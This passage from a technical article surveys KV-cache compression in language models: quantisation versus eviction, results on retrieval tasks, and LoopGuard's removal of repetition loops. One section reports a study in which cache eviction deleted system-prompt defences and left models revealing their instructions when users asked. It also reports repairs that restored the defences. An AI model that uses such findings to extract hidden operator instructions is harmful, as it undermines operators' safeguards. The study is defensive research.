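However, the comparison doesn't use equal amounts of memory. Going from 16 bits to 2 reduces memory by at most a factor of eight, while keeping 256 tokens of a 10,000-token solution reduces it by a factor of 39. KIVI also did badly on retrieval, where it lost nearly 15 points and was barely better than HeadKV. Its cache still held all the tokens, but their keys and values were damaged. Evidently, storing a token too coarsely can make it unusable even if no route has disappeared.

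Staniszewski and Łańcucki (2025) offer a fairer comparison in *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference*. Their method finds the directions along which keys and values vary most and stores the components along those directions more precisely than the rest. It leaves the first 4 and last 128 tokens uncompressed and restores the full-size cache before the model uses it. They test Llama 3.1 8B on tasks that include finding one value among many random key-value pairs and following a chain of variable assignments.

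| Method | Memory reduction | Finding a value | Following variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | none | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Every token, stored coarsely | 18–22 times | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| Eviction (H2O) | 8 times | 20.2 | 50.4 |
| Eviction (TOVA) | 8 times | 1.2 | 99.7 |

The method that kept every token used less than half the memory of the eviction methods and lost almost no performance. The eviction methods failed at finding values because they had deleted the tokens.

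TOVA did the multi-step task of following variables almost perfectly but failed completely at a single lookup. If eviction mainly broke chains of reads, following variables should have suffered more. TOVA probably keeps the variable assignments because they stand out from the text around them. Random pairs all look alike, so it can't identify which one the model will need.

### Restoring lost instructions

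A second way to tell lost tokens from unread ones is to restore the missing tokens without enlarging the cache. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* with system prompts, the instructions an operator gives a model before any user request. Each prompt contained a directive, which set out how to respond, and a defence, which told the model not to reveal its instructions. They compressed only the system prompt, using five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B.

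When the defence came first, the models mostly kept following the directive as more of the cache was deleted, but they began to reveal it on request. They leaked it less often again at very high compression, when they had lost too much of it to repeat. When the directive came first, the models soon stopped following it instead.

Chen and colleagues counted the entries left in the cache and found that several methods had deleted far more of the defence than of the directive. The difference was especially large for SnapKV and for StreamingLLM, which keeps only the first and most recent tokens. A user might therefore be wrong to conclude that the model had the defence in memory but didn't follow it.

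They then tried two repairs that left the total number of entries unchanged. One protected the defence's key sentence, which told the model not to disclose anything and gave it a refusal to use. The other deleted the same fraction of both parts. They scored each repair by averaging the gain in following the directive and the reduction in leaks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For StreamingLLM on Llama 3 8B, protecting the sentence scored 0.20 and deleting evenly from both parts scored 0.22. Neither repair scored above 0.05 with the other methods on this model.

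The repairs show that much of StreamingLLM's failure came from lost tokens, since the same model followed the defence more often when more of it was in the cache. They also show that deleting equal shares of both parts isn't enough. An eviction method called K-Norm already did so almost evenly and still performed badly, because it deleted the wrong tokens within each part.

### Attention locked into repetition

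To show that a model isn't reading tokens in its cache, we need the opposite result, in which the model fails with every token in its cache and recovers without being given any of them again. *LoopGuard*, by Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), comes closest to this result. They studied loops in which a model repeats the same passage until it reaches the length limit. During such a loop, some heads attend almost entirely to the latest repetitions, which leads the model to repeat the passage again.

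The researchers wrote two sets of prompts that provoke loops. One has the model extract structured data from long, noisy documents, and the other has it repeatedly draft, correct and expand a text. They tested Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B with a limit of 2,500 generated tokens per run, and counted a run as a loop if it came close to that limit and was highly repetitive.

LoopGuard checks for falling variety, text that is easy to compress, and unusually high confidence. If at least two of these signs appear and the repetition persists, it deletes the repeated passages. It keeps the first 32 tokens, a sparse sample of the distant text, and some recent text that isn't repetitive, up to 1,024 tokens in all.

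| Prompts and model | Loops with full cache | Loops with H2O | Loops with LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data, Qwen3 1.7B | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Structured data, Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Repeated revision, Qwen3 1.7B | 93.5% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| Repeated revision, Llama 3.2 1B | 94.7% | 100% | 2.3% |

Deleting tokens can't add information to a cache, so the cache must already have held whatever the models needed to escape the loop, and the repeated text must have prevented them from using it. Unlike the failures in the masking experiments, this one occurs in an undamaged model with nothing evicted from its cache.

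Shrinking the cache wasn't enough by itself to prevent loops. When the researchers pruned continuously without waiting for signs of a loop, 79.8% of runs still ended in one. When they used high confidence as the only warning sign, 35.4% did. Removing the repetitions once they had formed evidently mattered more than reducing the cache's size.

Induction heads may explain why the repetitions are so hard to escape. Suppose a head gives a score of 6 to each token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and a score of 0 to each of 1,000 other tokens. With one earlier copy, the token that followed it gets 29% of the attention. With ten copies, the tokens that followed them get 80% between them, and all of them favour the same next word. On this account, all the routes still work, but the one that copies repeated text is so effective that little attention is left for anything else. Xu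 and colleagues didn't identify the heads involved, so it's still a guess that induction heads cause these loops.

The experiment has other limits. Both models are very small, and the researchers found that larger models fell into loops later and less often. They designed the prompts to make the models fail, and they always chose the most likely next token, which makes loops more common. They measured whether the text stopped repeating, not whether it was correct, so a model may have escaped a loop without beginning to use the facts it had left unused.

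Xu and colleagues did test accuracy on a separate set of multi-step questions, where the model scored 53.6 with LoopGuard and 50.5 with the full cache. The difference is hard to interpret, because LoopGuard acts only after the model has generated 64 tokens and shows clear signs of repetition, while answers to such questions are usually a few words long.

LoopGuard also deletes much of the older text along with the repetitions, so we can't tell which deletion helped. A cleaner experiment would leave the cache untouched and only stop the heads from reading the repeated passages. If the model then answered correctly from a fact earlier in the text, and its answer changed when the researchers changed that fact, this would show that the fact was in the cache during the loop but the heads weren't reading it.
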